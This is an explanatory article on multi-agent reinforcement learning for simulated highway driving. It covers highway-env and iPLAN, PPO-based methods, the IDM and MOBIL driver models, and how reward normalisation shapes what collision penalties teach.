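# Teaching vehicles to avoid collisions in mixed highway traffic with multi-agent reinforcement learning

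## What is the driving task, and how do several vehicles learn it at once?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and shifts towards the actions that earned higher rewards. In research on automated driving, the programs drive a few vehicles on a simulated road alongside simulated human drivers, and practise keeping up their speed without hitting anyone. This mix of automated and human-driven vehicles is called mixed traffic. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, point out that automated vehicles now operate on public roads, and that simulation gives developers a cheap and safe way to test them.

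The highway version of this work began with highway-env, a small two-dimensional driving simulator that Edouard Leurent released in 2018. In its standard task, which the Farama Foundation's *Highway* page documents, one vehicle learns to drive fast among 50 others on four lanes for 40 seconds. In two papers from 2021, several vehicles learn at once. In *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic*, by Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues (2021), vehicles on a ramp and on the main road learn to make room for each other. For *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Lane Changing of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021) modified highway-env to study lane changes on a 520-metre, two-lane road, with one to six learning vehicles and as many simulated human drivers. In both papers, the learning vehicles cooperate and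 run copies of one shared network.

Wu, Chandra and colleagues (2023) make neither of those assumptions in *iPLAN*. Their vehicles share no network and exchange no messages, each vehicle pursues its own reward, and the human drivers around them differ in temperament. The researchers built Heterogeneous Highway, a multi-agent version of highway-env, for this purpose.

### One episode on the simulated highway

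An episode is one simulated drive. At the start, the simulator scatters 55 vehicles over an eight-lane highway. A learned policy drives five of them, called controlled vehicles. The other 50 are background vehicles, each of which follows a fixed driver model set to a normal, aggressive or conservative style. The drive lasts 90 steps, and each controlled vehicle makes one decision per step. Wu and colleagues give the length only in steps, but at highway-env's default rate of one decision per second, the drive would last 90 seconds and cover roughly two kilometres at the speeds the task rewards (20 to 30 metres per second). If a controlled vehicle hits another vehicle, the episode ends for that controlled vehicle, while the rest keep driving.

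Each controlled vehicle observes a table of itself and up to 15 other vehicles within 100 metres ahead or behind and 20 metres to either side. Each row holds an identifier, a position and a velocity. The first row gives the vehicle's own absolute position, and the other rows give positions relative to it. The vehicle receives no camera images, and the table has no column for driving style, so it can recognize an aggressive driver only by how that driver moves. It has little time to do so, because a car closing at 10 metres per second covers the full 100 metres in ten seconds.

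The vehicle chooses one of five actions: lane left, lane right, faster, slower or idle. According to the Farama Foundation's *Actions* page, an action changes a target lane or a target speed, and low-level controllers then steer and accelerate to reach it. If an action is unavailable, as with lane left in the leftmost lane, the simulator treats it as idle. There is no separate emergency brake, since "slower" only lowers the target speed. Leaving steering and acceleration to the controllers makes the learning problem much smaller, because the policy does not have to learn to keep a car straight. It also means that a crash can be traced to some vehicle's choice of lane or speed.

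The simulator needs few changes to run several such vehicles. The Farama Foundation's *The Multi-Agent setting* page shows that it returns one observation per controlled vehicle, accepts one action from each, and then moves all the vehicles at once. Each vehicle selects its action without access to the others' choices for that step.

### States, policies and returns

The state is the complete situation on the road at one step, including the position and velocity of all 55 vehicles. An observation is the part of the state that one vehicle receives. A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In practice it is a neural network, and in most of the methods below it outputs a probability for each of the five actions. The reward is a number that the simulator gives a vehicle after each step. In Heterogeneous Highway, a vehicle gets a little reward for speed and for keeping right,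 and loses some when it crashes. The sum of a vehicle's rewards over an episode is its return, and learning means changing the policy to increase the expected return.

Most algorithms give later rewards less weight than immediate ones. A reward *k* steps away is multiplied by γ to the power *k*, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the value that Zhou and colleagues used, a reward ten steps away keeps 90 per cent of its weight and one 90 steps away keeps 40 per cent. With γ = 0.9, a reward 90 steps away would keep less than a ten-thousandth of its weight, so a crash late in a 90-step drive would hardly affect decisions made at the beginning.

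The value of a situation is the return a vehicle can expect from then on if it keeps to its present policy. The advantage of an action is the expected return from taking it minus that value. Suppose a vehicle is stuck behind a slow car. If changing lanes usually leads to a higher return than its average choice would, changing lanes has a positive advantage, even if the return is low either way.

With several learners, the formal object is a partially observable stochastic game. It is a game because each player has a reward of its own, stochastic because chance helps to decide the next state, and partially observable because nobody sees the whole state. Wu and colleagues specify it by listing the players, the possible states, each player's actions, observations and rewards, a transition rule that gives the probability of the next state once everyone has acted, and the discount factor. They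 also attach to each driver a hidden parameter for its private motives, which others can only infer from its driving. Vehicle *i* then looks for the policy

$$\pi_i^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi_i}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_i\left(s^{t},a_1^{t},\dots,a_N^{t}\right)\right]$$

Here *T* is the number of steps, *s* is the state, *a* with a subscript is the action of one of the *N* vehicles, and 𝔼 is the average over all random outcomes. The reward of vehicle *i*, inside the brackets, depends on what all *N* vehicles do, but vehicle *i* can choose only its own policy. Its best policy depends on how the others drive, and the other learners are changing how they drive at the same time.

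### Why several learners are harder than one

When only one vehicle is learning, the background vehicles follow fixed rules, so if braking late behind a certain kind of driver went badly a thousand episodes ago, it will go badly now. When other vehicles are learning too, their behaviour changes during training and earlier experience can become outdated, a problem called non-stationarity. For example, a vehicle may learn to keep a long gap because another one brakes erratically early in training, and still keep it after the other has learned to drive smoothly. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, note that learners are then no longer mathematically guaranteed to settle on a good policy, and that a learner cannot always tell randomness in the environment from another learner's exploration.

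It is less clear how much this problem matters on the highway. Only four of the 54 other vehicles that a controlled vehicle might meet are learning, so most of the traffic doesn't change how it drives. The problem should be milder than in a game where every teammate is still learning.

A single program driving all five vehicles would avoid this problem, but it would have to choose among 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations of actions at each step, and each additional vehicle would multiply that number by five. It would also need a constant link to every vehicle.

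The other difficulty is working out which vehicle's actions changed the reward. If five vehicles share one team reward and one of them crashes, all five receive the same lower reward, although four may have driven well. Each has to learn from many episodes whether its own action contributed to the drop. Chen and colleagues warned that a single shared reward slows learning and limits a team to a small size. They instead gave each vehicle the average reward across itself and its near neighbours, reasoning that distant vehicles have little effect on its success.

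Zhou and colleagues compared that remedy, a local reward, with a reward shared by all vehicles at three traffic densities. Vehicles trained with the local reward received higher and less variable rewards at all three densities, and their advantage grew with the number of vehicles. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the study used only two random seeds (independent training runs from different random starting points), but its direction is what we would expect from the credit problem.

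### PPO and its multi-agent relatives

Most of the methods in this field extend one algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO trains two networks. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates values, and its estimates serve to compute advantages. Training alternates between driving for a while with the present policy and using the collected steps for several rounds of updates, which make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. The danger is overshooting: a batch of lucky lane changes could turn the policy into one that changes lanes constantly. PPO guards against this with the objective

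$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\right)\right]$$

in which *A* is the advantage and ρ is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With ε at the usual 0.2, take an action that the old policy chose 30 per cent of the time. If it turned out well, the objective stops rewarding any increase beyond 36 per cent; if it turned out badly, it stops rewarding any cut below 24. The next batch of driving can push further. Schulman and colleagues compared versions with and without the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. The clipped version averaged 0.82 and the unclipped one −0.39.

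The multi-agent methods differ in what information a vehicle can use while it learns. In decentralised training, each vehicle learns only from its own observations and rewards. In centralised training, a shared component receives information about all the controlled vehicles, and often the entire state. This is feasible because training takes place in a simulator, which can provide all of this information. After training, each vehicle acts on its own observation, without the shared component. Researchers call this combination centralised training with decentralised execution.

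In independent PPO (IPPO), the plain decentralised option, each vehicle runs PPO for itself and treats the other learners as part of its environment. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that IPPO matched or beat more elaborate methods on several maps of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small video-game battles in which each unit is a learner. This is surprising, because non-stationarity should make IPPO do badly. When they removed PPO's clipping, performance collapsed on all six maps they examined, and lowering the learning rate did not make up for it. They guess that clipping suppresses the destructive updates that a changing environment would otherwise cause.

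However, researchers use the name IPPO for two different methods. In the StarCraft work, all units share the weights of one actor and one critic, which *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) classifies as centralised training. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) gives each agent its own policy and value function. Wu and colleagues do the same for their IPPO vehicles, and their own method adds two modules to this controller that infer how neighbouring vehicles drive.

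Multi-Agent PPO (MAPPO) keeps the separate actors but gives the critic access to the global state, which on Heterogeneous Highway lists all 55 vehicles. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* that the critic is used only during training, so it can use information that no vehicle will have afterwards. If its input includes an aggressive driver 150 metres back, the critic can distinguish a crash caused by bad luck from one caused by a bad decision, which should make the advantages less noisy.

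It is doubtful that the wider view helps in practice. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that MAPPO and IPPO typically perform about equally well on the standard benchmarks. Implementation details can affect results more than the choice between the two. On one StarCraft map, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues compared an 80 per cent win rate for IPPO with a published figure of 0 for an early MAPPO. Yu and colleagues later achieved win rates of at least 98 per cent with both methods on the same map.

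QMIX starts from action values in place of a policy network. In the version that Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) describe in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, each vehicle has a network that scores its five possible actions from its own observations, and when driving it takes the action with the highest score. During training, a mixing network combines the scores of the chosen actions into one estimate for the team, and the team's reward corrects that estimate. Credit then flows back through the mixing network to the individual scores. The mixing network's weights depend on the full state, and they are never negative:

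$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i}\ge 0\quad\text{for every vehicle } i$$

Raising one vehicle's score can never lower the team's estimate. So if each vehicle picks its own best-scoring action, together they pick the best combination for the team without searching all 3,125 joint actions.

QMIX cannot represent some ordinary traffic situations exactly, because in its network a higher individual score always raises the team's score. For example, two controlled vehicles may be on either side of the same gap. If one moves in, the team gains; if both do, they collide; if neither does, nothing changes. Whether moving in is good for either vehicle depends on what the other does at the same moment, so QMIX can only approximate the values of these outcomes.

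QMIX and MAPPO also come from research on teams that share one reward, but in Heterogeneous Highway each vehicle has its own. Wu and colleagues therefore trained QMIX and MAPPO on the sum of the five vehicles' rewards, and IPPO and iPLAN on individual rewards. A difference in performance between the two pairs of methods may come from the central component, the summed reward and its credit problem, or both.

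## How are normal, aggressive and conservative drivers simulated?

Each background vehicle in Heterogeneous Highway follows a fixed driver model that consists of two formulas. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000, sets the vehicle's acceleration. MOBIL, which Kesting, Treiber and Helbing published in 2007, determines when it changes lanes. A driving style is a set of numbers for these formulas.

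### Keeping a distance

Under IDM, a driver speeds up towards a preferred speed and slows down when the car ahead is too close. Mu, Zhang and Park (2026) use the model for the human drivers in *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane-Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic*, and give the acceleration as

$$a=a_0\,(1-q_{speed}-q_{gap}),\qquad q_{speed}=(v/v_0)^{\delta},\qquad q_{gap}=(s^{*}/s)^{2}$$

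Here *v* is the vehicle's speed, *v*₀ the speed its driver wants, and *s* the gap to the car ahead. The constant *a*₀ is the acceleration from a standstill on an empty road. The exponent δ, which Mu and colleagues set to 4, controls how sharply the acceleration fades as the vehicle nears its desired speed. The desired gap *s*\* is

$$s^{*}=s_0+\max\left\{0,\;vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{a_0b_0}}\right\}$$

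where *s*₀ is the gap at a standstill, *T* the time gap in seconds that the driver likes to keep, Δ*v* the closing speed, and *b*₀ the braking that the driver finds comfortable. The last term adds room when the vehicle is catching up fast.

On an empty road, only the speed term matters, and the vehicle accelerates until it reaches *v*₀. In traffic, the gap term dominates. If the actual gap shrinks to half the desired gap, the gap term equals 4, and the vehicle brakes at three times *a*₀ or more.

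An IDM driver never looks away or misjudges a distance, so it rarely runs into a car that stays in its lane. Most of the danger therefore comes from lane changes. In Mu and colleagues' tests, lane changes and merges caused the few crashes that rule-driven vehicles had.

### Changing lanes

MOBIL stands for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes". The driver uses IDM to predict everyone's acceleration after a possible lane change, and moves over if

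$$\tilde a-a>p\left[(a_n-\tilde a_n)+(a_o-\tilde a_o)\right]+\Delta a_{th}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde a_n>-b_s$$

A tilde marks the acceleration after the lane change. *a* alone is the driver's own acceleration, while *n* marks the vehicle that would be behind the driver in the new lane and *o* marks the vehicle behind the driver now. The left side of the first condition is the driver's gain. The bracket is what the two followers lose, and the politeness factor *p* sets how much their loss counts. The threshold Δ*a*ₜₕ rules out lane changes for a trivial gain. The second condition is a safety check, in which *b*ₛ is the hardest braking the driver will force on the new follower. Mu and colleagues also require a minimum time between lane changes and ignore the old follower in some cases.

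### The three styles in iPLAN

Wu and colleagues adapted their normal, aggressive and conservative drivers from B-GAP, a 2022 project by Mavrogiannis, Chandra and Manocha on simulating varied driver behaviour. Chandra and Manocha also worked on iPLAN. The adapted models have these values:

| Parameter | Normal | Aggressive | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default speed (m/s) | 23 to 25 | 35 to 40 | 23 to 25 |
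| Maximum speed (m/s) | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Time gap *T* (s) | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Desired acceleration *a*₀ (m/s²) | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Desired deceleration *b*₀ (m/s²) | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Standstill gap *s*₀ (m) | 5 + *l* | 0.5 | 8 + *l* |

The letter *l* is the length of a vehicle. Two of the standstill gaps include it, presumably because the simulator measures distance from centre to centre. The aggressive driver's gap probably omits it by mistake, since two cars with centres half a metre apart would overlap.

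Suppose a driver of each style is travelling at 24 m/s and closing on the car ahead at 2 m/s, and all cars are 5 metres long. The normal driver's desired gap is about 52 metres, made up of 10 metres for the standstill gap, 36 for the time gap and 6 for the closing speed. The desired gap is about 65 metres for the conservative driver and about 33 for the aggressive driver, or 38 if the aggressive driver's formula should include the car length it leaves out. The time gap makes up most of the distance for all three.

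Assume the desired speed is 25 m/s for the normal and conservative drivers and 38 m/s for the aggressive one. When the car ahead is 40 metres away, the normal driver brakes at 4.7 m/s² and the conservative one at 4.9 m/s². The aggressive driver accelerates at about 1 m/s², or roughly holds its speed if the car length is added. The conservative driver brakes only slightly harder than the normal one, even though its desired gap is 13 metres longer, because *a*₀ multiplies the whole formula. A driver with gentle acceleration therefore also reacts gently to a gap that is too short.

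Some of these numbers are extreme. An aggressive driver's "desired" deceleration of 9 m/s² is close to the limit of ordinary tyres on dry asphalt, and an acceleration of 6 m/s² would take a car from 0 to 100 km/h in under five seconds.

### A fast car behind a slow one

The speeds matter more than the gaps. If a controlled vehicle is travelling at 22 m/s, about the average speed of iPLAN's own vehicles, and an aggressive driver comes up behind it at 38 m/s, the distance between them shrinks by 16 metres every second. Without braking, the aggressive driver would reach the controlled vehicle about six seconds after coming into view at 100 metres, which leaves the controlled vehicle time for six decisions.

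The controlled vehicle is fairly safe if it stays in its lane. At this closing speed, the aggressive driver's desired gap grows to about 87 metres, and at that distance the driver is already braking at 6 m/s². At that rate, it needs only about 21 metres to match the slower car's speed. Once it has settled in behind, it has a strong reason to change lanes, because an empty lane would let it accelerate at 5.3 m/s², compared with 1.2 m/s² for a normal driver and 0.8 m/s² for a conservative one in the same position. Wu and colleagues list no lane-change parameters by style, but the difference in speed is enough to make aggressive drivers more eager to overtake.

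The risk is much higher if the controlled vehicle changes lanes in front of the fast, aggressive driver. Even braking at 9 m/s², that driver needs a gap of 14 metres to slow by 16 m/s and match the controlled vehicle's speed. If the gap is shorter, the cars collide however well the driver model reacts. If the controlled vehicle were travelling at 30 m/s, the required gap would be under 4 metres, because it grows with the square of the speed difference.

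A slow policy can be safe largely because other drivers avoid hitting it. Every background driver has a desired speed of at least 23 m/s, so a vehicle travelling at 22 m/s seldom catches up with anyone and has little to avoid in front. Nearly all the other drivers catch up with it, and they then brake or overtake. The slow vehicle's best plan is to stay in its lane. Its low crash rate therefore partly measures how reliably IDM brakes, and a human driver looking at a phone would brake less reliably.

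Aggressive drivers also don't stay near the controlled vehicle for long. One that starts 500 metres behind it and meets no obstruction catches up in about half a minute, then pulls ahead and, on a straight road, doesn't return. Encounters with aggressive drivers should therefore be concentrated in the earlier part of the 90 steps.

### Mild and chaotic traffic

Wu and colleagues simulate 50 background vehicles in two mixes of the three driving styles. Mild traffic has 40 normal, 5 aggressive and 5 conservative drivers (80, 10 and 10 per cent). Chaotic traffic has 20 normal, 15 aggressive and 15 conservative drivers (40, 30 and 30 per cent).

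Chaotic traffic is more heterogeneous than mild traffic, as the paper says, but it is also faster and more aggressive. The average default speed, calculated from the middle of each speed range, rises from about 25 m/s in mild traffic to 28 m/s in chaotic traffic. All of that increase comes from the ten extra aggressive drivers, since conservative drivers travel at the same speeds as normal ones.

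So if a learning method does worse in chaotic traffic, the cause may be the variety of drivers, as Wu and colleagues suggest, or it may just be the fast cars. Testing the method on a road with 50 drivers, all aggressive, would show which, because the traffic would be fast but uniform.

 In Wu and colleagues' experiments, variety and aggression always rise together.

### A different kind of aggressive driver

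Mu and colleagues also simulate conservative, normal and aggressive drivers, for a study in which learned vehicles look for one another on a three-lane road and form close convoys. Their profiles cover lane changes as well as following:

| Parameter | Conservative | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration *a*₀ (m/s²) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Comfortable braking *b*₀ (m/s²) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
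| Time gap *T* (s) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Standstill gap *s*₀ (m) | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Politeness *p* | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Lane-change threshold Δ*a*ₜₕ (m/s²) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Braking forced on others *b*ₛ (m/s²) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

In the earlier example, at 24 m/s and closing at 2 m/s, these drivers' desired gaps would be about 72, 55 and 35 metres. These are close to iPLAN's 65, 52 and 33 metres, although the accelerations are only a third to two fifths of iPLAN's.

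The driving styles differ more clearly in their lane-change parameters. If changing lanes would increase a driver's acceleration by 1.5 m/s², reduce the new follower's by 1 m/s², and leave the old follower's unchanged, the aggressive driver would change lanes because it needs a gain of more than 0.6 m/s². The normal driver needs more than 1.8 m/s² and the conservative driver more than 3.0 m/s², so both would stay in their lanes. The aggressive driver will also force a follower to brake at up to 5 m/s², which is harder than the comfortable braking rate of any of the three drivers.

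However, all three styles have a desired speed of about 20 m/s, with individual drivers ranging from 18 to 22 m/s. Aggressive drivers here follow closely and cut in, whereas those in the other paper approach from behind 16 m/s faster than the rest of the traffic. A policy that learns to handle one kind of aggressive driver could therefore fail with the other.

### Aggressive is not the same as selfish

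Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* that a single scale from conservative to aggressive conflates aggressiveness with egoism. Aggressiveness is an individual trait that shows in how someone drives, while egoism is a social preference that concerns whose interests the driver counts. The two correlate, since egoistic drivers yield less and speed more, but a driver can be egoistic without being aggressive. Valiente and colleagues give the example of a conservative driver who is careful purely to protect himself.

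They express the preference as an angle φ, which psychologists call social value orientation:

$$R_i=r_i\cos\varphi+r_{-i}\sin\varphi$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the driver's own reward and *r*₋ᵢ is the reward of the others. At φ = 0° the driver considers only its own reward, and at φ = 90° it considers only the others' reward.

MOBIL's politeness factor, *p*, plays a similar role to the angle φ. Dividing the formula by cos φ leaves the driver's own reward plus tan φ times everyone else's, so *p* corresponds roughly to tan φ. By this conversion, Mu and colleagues' conservative driver has an angle of 45 degrees and their aggressive driver has an angle of 17 degrees. The drivers who keep long gaps in their profiles are also the considerate ones, so the trait is tied to the preference. None of the three profiles matches Valiente and colleagues' careful egoist, who would combine a two-second time gap with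 a politeness of zero.

The distinction is conceptual, and Valiente and colleagues don't measure how often the two differ on real roads. It still matters for a vehicle trying to change lanes, because whether the driver behind will make room depends on that driver's preference, and a long, steady following gap may be weak evidence of it.

### How human are these drivers?

Rahmani and colleagues conclude that IDM and MOBIL reproduce important features of traffic as a whole, but are poor at reproducing how much individual drivers vary and adapt. For example, iPLAN drivers of the same style all have the same time gap, acceleration and braking, and only their default speed varies.

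*HAD-Gen* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) instead takes driving styles from drone recordings of highway traffic. It groups drivers by how much of their time they spend at low, medium or high risk, judged by the time gap to the car ahead and by the closing speed divided by the distance. For each group, it then uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, to look for the reward weights that make the recorded drives more probable than computer-generated alternatives with the same starting point. Finally, it trains a policy for each style on that style's reward, with many vehicles learning together.

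The sorting produced 7,776 normal drivers, 2,297 cautious ones and 7 aggressive ones. Aggressive drivers were 0.07 per cent of the total, compared with 10 per cent in iPLAN's mild traffic and 30 per cent in its chaotic traffic. The comparison is rough because the definitions differ. Wang and colleagues count risky following but not speed itself, and their *cautious* policy drives at a median of about 40 m/s, the top of iPLAN's aggressive range. Even allowing for this difference, "mild" seems a misleading name for traffic in which one in ten drivers is aggressive. There may be good reasons to train on such traffic, since a policy learns little about drivers it almost never meets, but it shouldn't be treated as a sample of real traffic.

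Seven drivers is also a very small sample for learning a driving style. The inferred reward for aggressive drivers penalizes speed more than three times as heavily as the reward for normal drivers, which is hard to reconcile with the usual meaning of aggressive driving.

To measure realism, Wang and colleagues restarted recorded scenes with their policies controlling vehicles, then compared the simulated distributions of gaps, time gaps, closing risk and speed with the real ones. On two standard distance measures, where 0 means identical, the distributions of gaps, time gaps and closing risk all differed by less than 0.1. The speed distributions differed by about 0.35 and 0.37, with simulated speeds peaking at about 40 m/s and real speeds at about 35 m/s.

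The gap results look excellent, but the simulated vehicles crash far more often than human drivers do on a stretch of highway. In tests on recordings held back from training, with every vehicle driven in the same style, 6.9 per cent of normal vehicles collided, compared with 3.2 per cent of cautious and 13.6 per cent of aggressive ones. Wang and colleagues note that the recordings lack collisions and near misses. The gap results can be good despite the crashes because ordinary driving makes up most of the distribution of gaps, while crashes happen in its far tail, which is the part that matters for research on collisions.

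*Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (Qiu, Saviolo et al., 2026) presents PHASE, a system trained by self-play without human recordings. One policy drives every vehicle in computer-generated highway scenes and improves by interacting with copies of itself. The user gives each vehicle a destination, a target speed between 0 and 40 m/s, a limit on how strongly it may accelerate and brake, and a type, either car or articulated truck. PHASE has no named driving styles, but a high target speed and a loose limit on acceleration and braking would produce something like iPLAN's aggressive driver.

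Qiu and colleagues tested PHASE on 512 ten-second scenes, each with at least one lane change, from exiD, a set of recordings from German highways. PHASE succeeded for 96.3 per cent of vehicles, where success means reaching the destination without causing a collision with another vehicle. An earlier self-play method succeeded for 26.6 per cent.

They also compared PHASE with IDM. They passed 33,398 real trajectories and the simulated ones through a network trained to forecast motion, and measured the distance between the two sets in the network's internal representation. The Fréchet distance from real traffic was 6.35 for IDM and 5.52 for PHASE, and the energy distance was 0.0233 for IDM and 0.0186 for PHASE. Self-play in PHASE was therefore 13 per cent closer to real traffic by the first measure and 20 per cent closer by the second.

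This is a real but fairly modest improvement, and it suggests that IDM is not as bad as its reputation. The share of simulated trajectories that fell within the range of real ones was almost the same for both, at 96.8 per cent for IDM and 96.9 per cent for PHASE. Without knowing how far one sample of real traffic lies from another, we can't tell how much of the 5.52 is a fault in the simulation. The result also concerns IDM in general, and iPLAN's aggressive drivers, with their unusual speeds and accelerations, could match real traffic much less closely.

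In *PersonaDrive*, Srewa, Iddamsetty and colleagues (2026) had fifteen participants drive routes in the CARLA driving simulator three times each, under conservative, neutral and aggressive instructions. The aggressive instruction was to go as fast as possible without crashing, to tailgate, and to cut off merging vehicles. The same people averaged 9.8 miles per hour under the conservative instruction, 13.2 under the neutral and 17.5 under the aggressive. They drove 79 per cent faster when told to be aggressive than when told to be conservative.

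Srewa and colleagues then built a driving agent that looks up two moments similar to its current situation from the human drives in the chosen style and uses them as examples. The agent drove only 19.8 per cent faster in the aggressive style than in the conservative one, a quarter of the human difference. It drove different routes from the humans, which may explain part of the gap. Its main score measures completed routes and traffic violations, not how closely its driving resembles a human's. Each agent drove alone among ordinary simulated traffic, so the study doesn't show what happens when drivers with different styles meet.

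The human drives are probably more useful here than the agent, although they were slow and the participants were playing a role in a simulator, where a crash could not hurt them. The participants drove about a quarter slower under the conservative instruction than under the neutral one, whereas iPLAN gives both styles the same speed. Adding slower conservative drivers to Heterogeneous Highway would be simple and would reduce the slow policy's advantage, because a controlled vehicle at 22 m/s would then have to deal with cars in front of it.

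Better recordings may not solve the whole problem. Valiente and colleagues point out that models of how people drive among other people may not hold once automated vehicles join them. For instance, they expect that a driver stuck behind an overly cautious automated vehicle may become aggressive. In Heterogeneous Highway, a normal driver stays normal even after a minute behind a slow controlled vehicle.

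## What does a collision penalty actually teach?

A slow vehicle on the simulated highway is fairly safe because the drivers behind it brake, but whether a vehicle learns to drive slowly depends on its reward. According to Wu and colleagues' appendix, a controlled vehicle gets nothing per step at 20 m/s or less, 0.4 at 30 m/s or more, and a proportional amount in between. It also gets up to 0.1 per step for keeping right. If it hits another vehicle, it receives a one-time penalty of 1.

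The highway-env simulator rescales the reward before a vehicle receives it, and the rescaling matters much more than the penalty does. Before rescaling, a crash at these weights cancels the reward from two and a half steps at full speed. That penalty looks far too small, and if the vehicles had trained on these numbers, driving at full speed would have been worthwhile even for a vehicle that usually crashed.

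### How highway-env rescales the reward

In the source code that the Farama Foundation publishes, normalisation is on by default. It maps the lowest nominal reward, −1, to 0 and the highest, 0.5, to 1:

$$r'=\frac{r+1}{1.5}$$

| What happens in the step | Raw reward | Normalised reward |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s in the rightmost lane | 0.5 | 1 |
| 30 m/s in the leftmost lane | 0.4 | 0.93 |
| 20 m/s in the leftmost lane | 0 | 0.67 |
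| Crash at 30 m/s in the leftmost lane | −0.6 | 0.27 |
| Crash at 20 m/s in the leftmost lane | −1 | 0 |

Every step that a vehicle survives on the road now pays at least 0.67, however slowly it drives. The whole difference between 20 and 30 m/s shrinks to 0.27. A vehicle that crashes never receives a negative reward. It gets less for that one step, and then nothing, because its episode is over. (A vehicle that leaves the road gets 0 for each step it spends there, but by default its episode continues.)

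The code also deducts the same amount for every crash, whether the vehicle cuts in front of someone or someone runs into it from behind, and whether the cars touch at 1 m/s or 16 m/s.

### A shift that changes the best policy

According to the Farama Foundation's *Rewards* page, normalisation is harmless because "the optimal policy is invariant by scaling and shifting rewards". This is true of scaling: dividing every reward by 1.5 leaves the order of the policies as it was. It is also true of shifting if every drive lasts equally long. On the highway, though, a crash ends the drive. If *T* is the number of steps a vehicle drives and the simulator adds a constant *c* to each reward, the expected return becomes

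$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t+c)\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\right]+c\,\mathbb{E}[T]$$

The last term is *c* times the expected survival time. If every policy drove all 90 steps, the term would be 90*c* for all of them and wouldn't affect their ranking. When some policies crash earlier than others, the term rewards longer survival. In highway-env, *c* is 1 before the division by 1.5, so each extra step of survival adds twice the maximum raw reward per step.

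This bonus is equivalent to a larger crash penalty. After a crash, a vehicle receives 0 for the rest of the drive, and a normalised 0 corresponds to a raw −1. Normalisation therefore ranks policies exactly as if the simulator deducted 1 point for the crash and another for every remaining step. A vehicle that crashes at step 30 of 90 would lose 61 points instead of 1.

The Farama Foundation's reason for forbidding negative rewards shows that adding a constant to every reward can change what a vehicle learns. A vehicle that would lose reward at every step may learn to end the episode early by crashing. Adding a constant large enough to make all the rewards positive removes that incentive. The practice is therefore sensible, even though the general claim that such shifts make no difference is wrong for this task.

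*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) describes a vehicle whose path is blocked by an obstacle. A human driver would wait, but the vehicle drives into the obstacle because the accumulated penalty for making no progress would exceed the penalty for colliding. If the penalties were 0.1 for each step of waiting and 1 for a collision, waiting more than ten steps would be penalized more than colliding.

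### Two policies and two winners

In Wu and colleagues' chaotic traffic, MAPPO vehicles drove fast and crashed early, while iPLAN vehicles drove slowly and lasted longer. The policies' average speeds and survival times are enough to estimate each one's reward on either scale, though Wu and colleagues don't make this comparison. The estimates below leave out the lane reward and the crash step, and assume every vehicle drove at its policy's average speed.

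| | MAPPO | iPLAN |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed (m/s) | 29.46 | 21.61 |
| Survival time (steps) | 42.31 | 76.20 |
| Raw reward per step | 0.378 | 0.064 |
| Raw total | 16 | 5 |
| Normalised reward per step | 0.919 | 0.710 |
| Normalised total | 39 | 54 |

Under the fast policy, 84 per cent of vehicles crash, yet its total raw reward is more than three times that of the slow policy. The slow policy scores comfortably higher when rewards are normalised. Adding the crash penalty would not change either ranking, because it lowers each of the four totals by less than one point.

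The fast policy earned more reward per step than the slow policy but survived only 56 per cent as long. The share of the slow policy's survival time it needed to match the slow policy's total reward is the slow policy's reward per step divided by its own. That share is 17 per cent on the raw reward scale and 77 per cent on the normalised one, so the fast policy earned more in total on the raw scale but less on the normalised one.

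Wu and colleagues list only the raw weights, but their published returns show that normalisation must have been on. In a separate set of test drives, MAPPO's vehicles survived 44.60 steps on average and had an average return of 43.70. Raw rewards can't exceed 0.5 per step, so without normalisation the average return could be at most 22.3. On the normalised scale, those vehicles' speed and crash rate imply a return of between 41 and 44, depending on which lanes they used. On PyPI's *Heterogeneous Highway-env for iPLAN* page, the researchers list new driver models, support for several learning vehicles and new traffic scenarios as the major changes in their version of the simulator, but no changes to the reward.

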